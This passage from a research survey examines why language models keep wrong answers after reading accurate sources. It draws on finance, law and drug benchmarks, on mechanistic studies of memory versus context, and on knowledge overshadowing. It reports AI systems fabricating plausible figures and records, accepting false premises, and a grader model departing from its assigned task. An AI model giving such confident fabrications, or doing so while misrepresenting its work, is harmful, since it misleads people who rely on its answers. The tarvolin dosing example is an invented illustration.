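The models gave 944 confident wrong answers, which the grading program sorted by fixed rules. In 57% of them, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. For example, a table headed "in thousands" might list 4,512, and a model might report it as 4,512 dollars. In another 30%, the model found the right line but took the figure for the wrong period or column. The remaining 13% involved the wrong item.

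In 87% of the confident errors, the model had apparently found the right line and then misreported it. These are close to residual errors, although nobody recorded what the models would have answered from memory. The quotation check could not detect them because the quotation was genuine and contained the digits in the answer, as in the tarvolin example.

The models in this test are small, and the best did well on some tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 94% on current figures and 93% on prior-period figures, while Ministral-3-8B scored 93% and 65%. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they still make some. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes one among the failures of what it calls large-scale models, in which a model had to calculate a company's annual growth in net assets. The model compared the right periods and correctly answered 6.19% when this was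 the only question. It used the wrong comparison period when it had to fill in a whole table for another company, giving −3.25% instead of −4.22%. Growth in operating profit was easier because the income statement prints the previous year's figure in the next column. These are only two examples, from different companies, so filling in the table may not have caused the error.

A model can also confuse financial periods while searching, before it reads the source text. This was the most common error pattern in *FinRetrieval* (2026), where AI agents had to fetch figures from a financial database. If a company's financial year does not start in January, its first quarter differs from the first quarter of the calendar year. An agent that left out the word "fiscal" when searching got data for the wrong months, an error that better reading would not fix.

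Some wrong numbers have no obvious origin in the document. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million when the figure in the filing was $2,977 million. The digits "2,94" did not appear in the relevant part of the filing. We would need the model's answer without the filing to know whether it kept that answer or gave a third one that matched neither that answer nor the filing.

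### Law

In *Hallucination-Free?*, an early study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 questions to three commercial products and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading information on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on one in three. The sellers had advertised that retrieval avoided or even eliminated such errors.

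Many of the errors concerned who had said something or whether it was still law. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying a fraudulent loan. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, it credited the court with recognising users' intellectual property rights, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Lexis+ AI presented one rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

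In each of these cases the tool named a real decision, so a reader would have had to open the decision to find the mistake. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a genuine citation is not enough, because a source supports a legal claim only if it has authority in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and for that particular point. Magesh and colleagues could not examine how the products worked internally, so we don't know which of these errors arose in the search and which in the reading.

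Newer models still have this problem. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems that combined two search methods with four models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The 317 test questions covered the European data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. When GPT-5 answered the GDPR questions using a keyword search, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim because they averaged about 18 claims each. With the other search method, 36.2% of its answers contained an unsupported claim.

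Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. The broader rate includes those claims too, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 16.6% of answers failed the strict test and 8.3% failed the broad one. At least one of these rates does not follow its stated definition, so the strict figures are hard to use.

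The systems did particularly badly on questions with false assumptions. When asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, many accepted the premise and built an answer on it, although the GDPR has no such requirement. On GDPR questions that a legal expert wrote separately, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 30.8% of answers to questions with false assumptions and 15.6% of answers to general ones, though the first figure is based on only 26 questions. In the 2024 test, by contrast, the tools were most accurate on questions with false assumptions, so the weakness may depend on the questions used. The main set in the newer test has only three questions that depend on a date or jurisdiction, which is too few to measure that kind of error.

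*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing, extending or correcting it. The researchers asked each question with no source text and then with both laws in the context, which is close to a gold-passage test.

They report accuracy in each condition but not what happened to each wrong answer. Still, the two figures set a limit on how many of a model's initial errors could have survived. If $A_m$ is accuracy from memory and $A_t$ is accuracy with the texts, the share of initial errors that survived is at most

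$$\frac{1 - A_t}{1 - A_m}$$

The true share is lower if the texts led the model to get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

| Model | From memory | With both laws | Initial errors that survived, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 60% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 8% |

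The remaining errors include new wrong answers, which match neither the model's original answer nor the source text, as well as errors the model kept. A related Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have favoured Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also warned that the texts might be incomplete or incorrect, and a similar warning lowered scores in FaithEval even when the passages were sound. Still, the larger models clearly used the texts well on a task that smaller models found hard.

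Molfetta and colleagues single out implicit repeal, in which a new law replaces an old one without saying so, but their results don't show that it is unusually hard. Five of the seven models scored lowest, or joint lowest, on explicit repeals. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 88.8% on explicit repeals and 92.5% on implicit ones. With 161 questions of each type, a gap that small could be due to chance.

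One example shows why an explicit repeal can still be difficult for a model. A question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation had come into force. The new regulation replaced the earlier rules for saithe but left herring under a different regulation. One wrong answer is that the new regulation repealed all earlier catch rules that year. A model that accounts for the repeal but not its limits will choose this answer, making an error about scope that looks like one about dates.

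The same study tested models on texts deliberately altered to be false, and accuracy fell to between 13% and 32%. These results measure how readily models accept false sources, so they are not evidence about the errors models keep after seeing a correct one.

### Drug information

*ClashEval*'s drug questions, described earlier, are still the best evidence on how models answer questions about doses when given a passage containing the correct answer. DrugAudit, a much larger test from 2026, covers more kinds of drug claims but does not give models the source passage.

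*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew 3,772 questions from eight drug databases. Another model graded each answer, giving one point if it was correct and half a point if it was partly correct. Without tools, GPT-5 averaged 0.24 on single facts, 0.34 on specific numerical values and 0.51 on yes-or-no questions. It declined to answer more than half of all the questions, so these scores don't measure how often it was confidently wrong. DrugClaw, the researchers' own system for searching the databases, averaged 0.67 on numerical values, but that average excludes about half of its answers because the grading model produced no usable verdict on them.

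One question was how many reports of nausea the US drug regulator's database holds for atenolol, a blood pressure drug. The reference answer was 7,618. An agent called DeepEvidence answered 5,016,555, which is about the number for all drugs together. Another agent, Biomni, answered zero because its query failed to match the drug's name.

Biomni also gave a potency of 10 micromolar for the heart drug amiodarone against the protein EGFR, along with a cell line and a record number. The database has no such record. Wang and colleagues point out that the figure had the right unit and a plausible size, which would make the error hard to spot by eye. Biomni should have replied that there was no data, and no gold passage could have supplied the correct figure because there isn't one.

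### General statements and familiar words

A model can misstate which population a finding covers even when the claim contains no number. A scientific abstract may say that a treatment reduces pain without saying in whom, or how often. Linguists call such sentences generics. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how members of the public, scientists and two leading language models interpreted them, and found that the models may read them more broadly than the writers intended. A summary by such a model could extend a finding to people the study never covered. The paper examines interpretation and does not give an error rate for models' answers.

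Most of the evidence on words with both a technical and an everyday meaning comes from Wu and Xiao's tests on redefined vocabulary, described earlier. A similar problem occurs in finance, where agents in *FinRetrieval* that were asked for "net revenue" sometimes fetched "total revenue", a different line in the accounts.

The person asking can also introduce the ambiguity. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer often describe their case in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, and that a model may then build on the mistake. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

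### Counts are not rates

The heart guideline audit found 25 errors about numbers and six about populations, but these counts don't show that models handle populations better. Masimov and colleagues did not categorize the claims that the checker accepted, so the error rate for each type is unknown. If the answers had contained 1,000 claims with a number and 100 about which patients qualify, for example, the error rates would be 2.5% for numbers and 6% for populations.

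*Show Your Work* is unusual in reporting both the number of errors of each kind and the accuracy on each kind of question. Errors of scale or unit were the most numerous, but accuracy was lowest on questions about numbers in running text. The error counts depend partly on the choice of questions, because a test with more questions about units will produce more unit errors.

The table below therefore rates the strength of the evidence that each type of error occurs and that it persists after the model is shown the source text. It does not rank the types by risk.

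| Type of claim | Example of an error | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds and units | 175 beats per minute instead of 170 | Strong. It is the largest group in the heart audit, and small models misreported the scale of figures even after finding the right line. |
| Graded strength | A Class IIa recommendation presented as Class I | Good that it occurs, with 22 confirmed errors about strength or grade. Weak on whether it survives the source, because those answers came from memory. |
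| Population and exceptions | A count for all drugs given as the count for atenolol | Moderate. There are clear cases in several fields but few counts, and no reliable rate. |
| Version or date | Last year's figure reported as this year's | Strong for small models reading company accounts. In European law, larger models got most questions right with both texts. |
| Attribution | A defendant's statement credited to the court | Moderate. Legal experts checked the examples by hand, but the search may have caused some of them. |
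| Terms with a technical and an everyday meaning | "Net revenue" read as "total revenue" | Limited. The best tests supply definitions, but some of their questions are faulty. |

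## How can memory override a passage the model has read?

A language model chooses each token it writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Both the passage and the model's training can raise these scores, so a wrong answer strongly favoured by training can still outscore the passage's answer, even when reading the passage raises that answer's score a lot. Researchers have traced parts of this process inside small open models. Tests on larger models show that the instructions in the prompt often matter more than how well the model learned its own answer in training.

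### Two candidates in one sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head working on the last token of the prompt gives each earlier token a weight and copies information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and seems to hold many of the facts learned in training. The outputs of both parts are added to the list that was already there:

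$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is a token's list of numbers after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into scores and then into probabilities.

Each part of a transformer only adds to the list, so the model can hold two candidate answers at once. In the tarvolin example, an attention head might copy "105" from the guideline sentence while a feed-forward block adds support for "100" from the old edition. This raises the scores of both numbers, and the model usually writes the one with the higher total.

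Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced such a contest in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They took questions about capital cities that the models could answer and put a false sentence before each one, such as "The capital of France is Rome." They then switched off parts of the model, or blocked attention between particular words, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Their account has three stages:

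1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add related information to the words of the prompt.
2. Attention then carries the question to the last token, starting with the relation ("capital of") and followed by the subject ("France").
3. In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring candidate answers to the last token.

The conflict arises at the third stage, where some heads, called memory heads, mostly bring "Paris", and others, called context heads, mostly bring "Rome".

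The false sentence also helped the model recall the correct answer. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" in that sentence made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" made "Paris" less likely, so the country's name was apparently prompting the recall. A drug's name in a guideline sentence might prompt recall of an outdated dose in the same way, though this experiment covered only capitals. If the text also contained the recalled answer, GPT-2 XL chose it 97.6% of the time, copying it from the text.

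To test whether these heads affect the answer, Jin and colleagues removed some of them from eight models. Removing heads that worked against memory raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the context raised the average share of answers taken from the false sentence from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is good evidence that the heads matter for simple questions with one-word answers. In these tests, though, the memory was right and the text was wrong, which is the reverse of a retained error.

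### Losing what the model has read

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked at longer answers written from accurate source text, which is closer to a test of residual errors. They studied Llama 2 7B on a set of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations, and they gave each answer two scores:

- **Use of the context.** They took the 10% of context tokens that each head attended to most, and measured how similar the model's representation of those tokens was to its representation of the token it was writing.
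- **Use of memory.** They measured how much each feed-forward block changed the model's provisional prediction of the next token.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The late feed-forward blocks changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually attended to the right text and that the model lost the information later, as it wrote.

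The researchers then added noise to the attention of the heads that copy text and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Each change lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same change did in other parts of the model.

The results are weaker evidence about memory than about copying. The memory score counts every change that a feed-forward block makes to the prediction, including any that help process the passage. The score was also lower when the model had already learned the correct answer, so a high score may reflect either a guess or a firmly stored mistake. The study did not record what the model would have answered without the source, so we can't tell how many hallucinations repeated that answer.

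Jin and colleagues found that switching off the late feed-forward blocks had little or no effect. This seems to contradict *ReDeEP*, but both results may be right, because Jin and colleagues removed the blocks' contribution to a one-word answer, while the *ReDeEP* experiment amplified it in longer texts.

### Heads that change sides

Removing the attention heads that carry the remembered answer is not a simple repair, because a head's effect can depend on how the passage is written. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2B false information about capitals, either in a single sentence or in a fluent paragraph, and switched off one head at a time. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the text's answer with the single sentence, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the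 text's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

Changes that help individually can also work against each other when combined. With the false paragraph, the correct remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Changing the most helpful component raised that to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

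Li and colleagues conclude that the same attention head can carry information from both memory and the passage, and that what it does depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Heads still show some consistency in their roles. Those that Jin and colleagues identified using single sentences also worked as expected on longer, rewritten passages. But a head's behaviour in one test doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on a different kind of text.

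The way a prompt describes its source also affects whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and changed only how the prompt presented it. Qwen2.5 7B followed claims introduced with "definitely" 90% of the time, but those introduced as an unverified rumour only 14% of the time. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracked this difference. Swapping that pattern between matching prompts reproduced 68% of the effect in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model.

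In the same study, the researchers could read a claim's authority almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers on questions about states and countries. Yet changing those numbers at any single layer shifted the model's choice by less than four percentage points. A model may therefore represent a source's authority without using that information much.

### The odds calculation

The final step from scores to probabilities has a useful property. The odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores, so adding a fixed amount to one score multiplies that answer's odds. An extra 2.3, for example, multiplies them by about ten. This makes it natural to describe the contest with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

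$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds from memory. The likelihood ratio, or the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the passage would be if its answer were right than if the remembered answer were.

Suppose a model is choosing between two values, and its memory gives the wrong one a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If the model treats the passage as ten-to-one evidence for the right value, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1. The wrong value still has a probability of about 91%, so the model retains the wrong answer. If memory instead gives the wrong value a probability of 60%, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. The same passage reduces them to 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%, so the model switches to the right value.

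This formula describes the model's behaviour, but it has not been shown to be the mechanism behind it. We can always divide the odds after the passage by the odds before it and call the result the strength of the evidence, so the formula fits any behaviour. It makes a prediction only if some part of it stays the same from case to case. None of the experiments on attention heads found a part of the model that stores a prior and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio.

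Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested a more specific version. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, in which a tool, a user or another source proposed an answer to a problem. They describe the result with this equation:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

In this equation, $v$ is the proposed answer and $y$ is an alternative. The model's probabilities are $q$ before the proposal and $p$ after it, and $\phi$ is the push that the proposal gives to $v$. The weight $w$ measures how much the model's earlier preference still counts. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would have a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

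The next table applies these weights to the invented example, keeping the evidence at ten to one.

| Wrong value, from memory | After the passage, weight 1 | Weight 0.65 | Weight 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 91% | 66% | 20% |
| 60% | 13% | 12% | 10% |

With a weight of 0.20, the passage overrides even the 99% memory. This would help explain why models kept only a few per cent of their wrong answers in the tests with accurate passages. However, weights measured on arithmetic may not apply to medical guidelines.

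Kawada and Kellis also found that, in both Llama and Qwen, about 80% of the way through the network, the proposed answer reached the position where the model forms its own answer. Proposing an answer raised that answer's score nine times as much as it lowered the correct answer's score. So the correct answer keeps most of its score even when it loses, and a small change in the prompt could bring it back.

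On one type of logic problem, the models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, but then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. They were therefore not weighing evidence as a careful person would, and the equation does not simply measure their judgement of whether the proposed answer is right.

Repeated evidence complicates the formula further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same kind of odds to describe how models learn from examples in a prompt, but it has to include a discount because the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

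### Persuasion and susceptibility

The odds calculation compares two answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed measures that cover every possible answer. Their persuasion score is the distance between the model's probabilities with a context $c$ and without it:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

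The sum runs over all answers $a$ to the question $q$. A score of zero means the context changed nothing. A question's susceptibility score is its average persuasion score over many contexts, so it measures how easily text of any kind can change the model's answer.

In the two-value example with full weight on memory, the passage has a persuasion score of 0.13 when the model starts 99% sure and 0.48 when it starts 60% sure. The same passage can therefore score high with one model and low with another.

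Du and colleagues computed these scores for six models from Pythia, an open family whose training text is public. They used 122 types of question about real and invented people, places and things. For nearly all types, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than contexts that didn't. Adding "definitely" made a context more persuasive on yes-or-no questions but rarely on open ones.

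The model's answers about familiar subjects were harder to change. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types of open question. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

The persuasion score does not show whether a passage moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. A misleading passage that raised the probability of the wrong value from 60% to 94% would still score 0.30. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address this with a targeted score, which measures how far a context moves the model's probabilities towards a chosen answer. For residual errors, the chosen answer would be the one in the gold passage.

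### Size, phrasing and length

Models differ in how often they give a remembered answer instead of the one in the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on false statements about capitals, companies, books and other subjects, and found that larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often. Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 21 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models.

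Phrasing had a much larger effect. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3 14B never gave the remembered answer when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. These were raw text prompts, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. Still, we can't measure how strongly a model holds a fact from a single wording.

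Replacing the short false statement with a fluent paragraph made all 31 models more likely to follow the text, with a median rise of 19 points. In the Pythia models, repeating the false sentence once raised the share of answers that followed it to between 85% and 97%.

An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, made some models follow the sentence more and others follow it much less. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested far longer contexts in *Harnessing the Unseen*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B passages that either agreed or disagreed with the model's memory, and surrounded them with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. As the context grew, the models gave the remembered answer more often, even though the passage contradicted it. Llama's accuracy differed by up to 10 points between agreeing and disagreeing passages. A sentence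 that corrects a model on a short page may therefore fail in a long file.

### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of knowledge conflict disagree partly because they test different situations. He distinguishes three:

- The model sees a document on its own. He expects the quality of the document to matter most.
- The model's own answer is also in play, for example because it has already stated it. He expects the strength of the memory to matter most.
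- The instructions say which source to use. He expects the model mainly to follow them.

He tested this with 9,970 calls to five models. Most of the calls used 450 general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a film. He sorted the questions into three groups by how well known their subjects were, measured by monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia article. Each "document" was a single sentence that confidently gave a false answer.

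Every model first answered the questions with no document, then answered them again in three ways: with the document alone, with a reminder of its earlier answer in the same message, and in a conversation where its earlier answer appeared as its own previous turn. In a separate test on 100 questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the document's false answer.

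| Model | Document alone | With a reminder | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

All five models followed the document about 100% of the time when the prompt told them to use only the document. In most models, no other change had as large an effect.

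Because the documents were false, these figures measure how much the models deferred to them, not how accurate the models were. They suggest, but don't prove, that the same models would also accept a true correction stated just as plainly.

In the conversation test, the second message began by announcing that a new source disagreed, but the test with a lone document had no such announcement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% might therefore come from the model's earlier commitment to an answer, from the announcement, or from both. About a quarter of DeepSeek V3's replies gave neither answer, so its low figure doesn't mean that it kept its own answer in the other 46.6% of cases.

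The gap between obscure and famous subjects described earlier comes from this conversation test, and its size varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false document on 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the famous ones. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 94.6% and 71.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely differed between the two groups. Across the five models, each roughly 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. Jeripity Venkata also used how often people had edited the subject's database entry as a sign of inconsistent information, but this made no difference.

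He had expected models to keep their wrong answers more often than their correct ones, but found no sign of this. With the reminder, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right, so it tended to keep correct answers more often than wrong ones. The other four models showed no significant difference.

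### When the task decides

A plain instruction does not always stop memory from overriding a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models different tasks using the same facts. They first identified each model's beliefs by asking about them in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that an asteroid impact had led to the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

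They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, five kinds of task:

| Task | Effect of a contradicting passage |
| --- | --- |
| Copy a sentence that answers the question | Little or none |
| Answer only from the passage | Every model did worse; GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points with absurd passages |
| Answer only from memory | Every model did worse; GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with plausible passages and to 71.8% with absurd ones |
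| Give both the passage's answer and the remembered one | Models did worse and often left one answer out |
| Compare two passages that disagree | Models did better when the contradicting passage was absurd |

GPT-5.2's 31-point drop contrasts with the near-perfect compliance in Jeripity Venkata's test. His documents stated the answer in one sentence, while these passages often required the model to rephrase or infer it, and some of their claims were absurd. In *FaithEval*, GPT-4o also resisted strange claims even when told to rely on the text. Telling a model to use only the passage seems to work better when it can copy the answer than when it has to work it out. Specialist questions often require working out the answer, since a reader must match a rule to a patient or a contract.

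Repeating a plausible passage helped models follow it about as much as explaining why it was right. When the task required memory, repetition hurt performance less than the explanation did.

The same conflict can distort the grading of such tests. When GPT-4o judged 50 free-text answers against a key, it agreed with people less than people agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect). In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The answer was also yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was only supposed to check the answer against the key.

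## Why are errors about obscure facts held so firmly?

An obscure fact often resembles a better-known one, which the model may have learned instead. In training, a model may have seen the usual threshold for a treatment hundreds of times but the exception for one group of patients only once. It may then give the usual threshold when asked about that group. A passage stating the exception has to override this strongly learned answer. Researchers have produced this kind of error by controlling how often each fact appears in training, but they have not yet measured how often it persists after the model is shown an accurate passage.

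### Common neighbours

The familiar claim that a model gives in place of an obscure fact can be an older guideline value, the rule for the usual patient group, a textbook simplification or a popular misconception. Without such a claim, a model tends to guess, and its guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

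Older models learned little about obscure subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on about 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters and only 19% for a version of GPT-3. Larger models had mostly learned more about popular subjects. For some types of question, the models often gave the most common answer, such as "red" when asked for a colour. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites the theoretical explanation that a model with limited capacity can favour frequent knowledge over rare facts.

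Firmly held errors seem to require a familiar subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in Llama 3 8B, wrong answers based on strong associations with the subject arose mainly when the subject was popular. Among the least popular subjects, the rate was 1%. Many specialist questions combine a familiar subject with a rare detail. Chronic kidney disease, for example, is a common topic even if a particular dosing exception is not. Familiarity would also help explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on Wu and Xiao's redefined common words than on their made-up ones, since a made-up word has no established meaning to interfere.

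### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call the effect knowledge overshadowing. Suppose a question contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and $y$ is the answer. Condition $A$ overshadows $B$ when

$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

In other words, the model gives nearly the same answers whether or not the question includes $B$.

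The researchers first looked for examples in OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model's answer was Albert Einstein. The word "not" had almost no effect. In the training text, the positive version outnumbered the negative one by 11,365 mentions to 7,265, so the imbalance doesn't have to be large for this error to occur. They reported only five such examples, which show that the effect occurs but not how often.

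They then trained several models on invented facts, so that nothing the models already knew could interfere. In one task, many events shared one location and a few had another. For example, a set might place five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the test was whether the model would then place the Istanbul event in Dubai. They measured this with a relative error rate:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare case})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common case})}$$

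The denominator adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer. The table shows $R$ for the location task as the ratio of common to rare cases increased.

| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The training data contained the right answer for every rare case, but the models still gave the common answer much of the time. Removing false statements from training text would therefore not prevent these errors. Misconceptions differ because the training text itself contains the wrong answer.

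### The log-linear law

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, related the error rate to three quantities:

- **Relative popularity, $P$.** This is the number of training examples of the common case divided by the number of examples of the rare one.
- **Relative length, $L$.** This is the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count "singer" as one token and the rest as six, so $L = 7$.
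- **Model size, $S$.** This is the number of parameters.

They trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them set $P$ and $L$ exactly, and changed one quantity at a time. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, every doubling of $P$ adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. The researchers used the fitted lines to predict error rates in models they had trained on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8% of the true rate on average.

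We can check the popularity part of the law against the earlier location results. Llama 2's error rate rose by 23 points between ratios of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would put it at 60.4% for 25 to 1 and 67.4% for 50 to 1, very close to the observed 59.4% and 67.8%. The fit is much worse for GPT-J, where the line gives 47.6% and 61.8% but the observed rates were 40.2% and 52.4%. The law can also hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm keeps growing after the error rate reaches its maximum of 100%. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, Llama 2 and Mistral had already reached that maximum at a ratio of 100 to 1.

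Model size has the weakest support of the three explanations. In those 2024 tests, the average error rate across all ratios was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for one about 17 times larger, and it barely changed across the three sizes in between. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged about 90%, but they belong to other families, so they differ from Pythia in more than size.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect as overgeneralization: the model learns a common pattern so well that it applies it to the exceptions. As evidence, they report that errors increased when they raised weight decay, a training setting that helps models generalize. They also derived a mathematical limit on prediction error that falls as the common case gets more examples. The limit covers only the common case, so it fits the explanation but doesn't prove that predictions get worse on the exceptions.

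Fame alone does not predict these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* asked models to choose between two scientists and found that they made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. Overshadowing depends on how strongly the words of a question are linked to an answer, and a famous name may have no particular link to those words.

### The tarvolin example again

In the invented guideline, the general threshold is 95 g/L and the dialysis threshold is 105 g/L. Suppose a model's training text contains the general threshold 50 times and the dialysis threshold once, so $P = 50$. We ask a 20-token question about a patient on dialysis, and two of the tokens are "on dialysis", so $L = 20/2 = 10$.

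Suppose the model answers 95 to 90% of questions about patients who are not on dialysis, where 95 is correct, and to 63% of questions about patients who are on dialysis, where it is wrong. The relative error rate is then $0.63/0.90 = 70\%$.

If this model followed Llama 2's line from the location task, the rate would fall by about 23 percentage points for each tenfold drop in $P$. With only five general statements for each statement about dialysis, the rate would be about 47%, and the model would give 95 as its answer to about 42% of the dialysis questions.

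Longer questions would make things worse. Adding 80 tokens of medical history raises $L$ from 10 to 50, even though the deciding words are still there. Real clinical questions often contain a long history and a short but crucial detail.

### Overshadowing with the text in view

Neither study gave a model an accurate passage stating the rare fact, so neither measured the errors that remain after a model sees the source text. In some of the 2025 study's tests, however, the prompt did contain the information that determined the answer.

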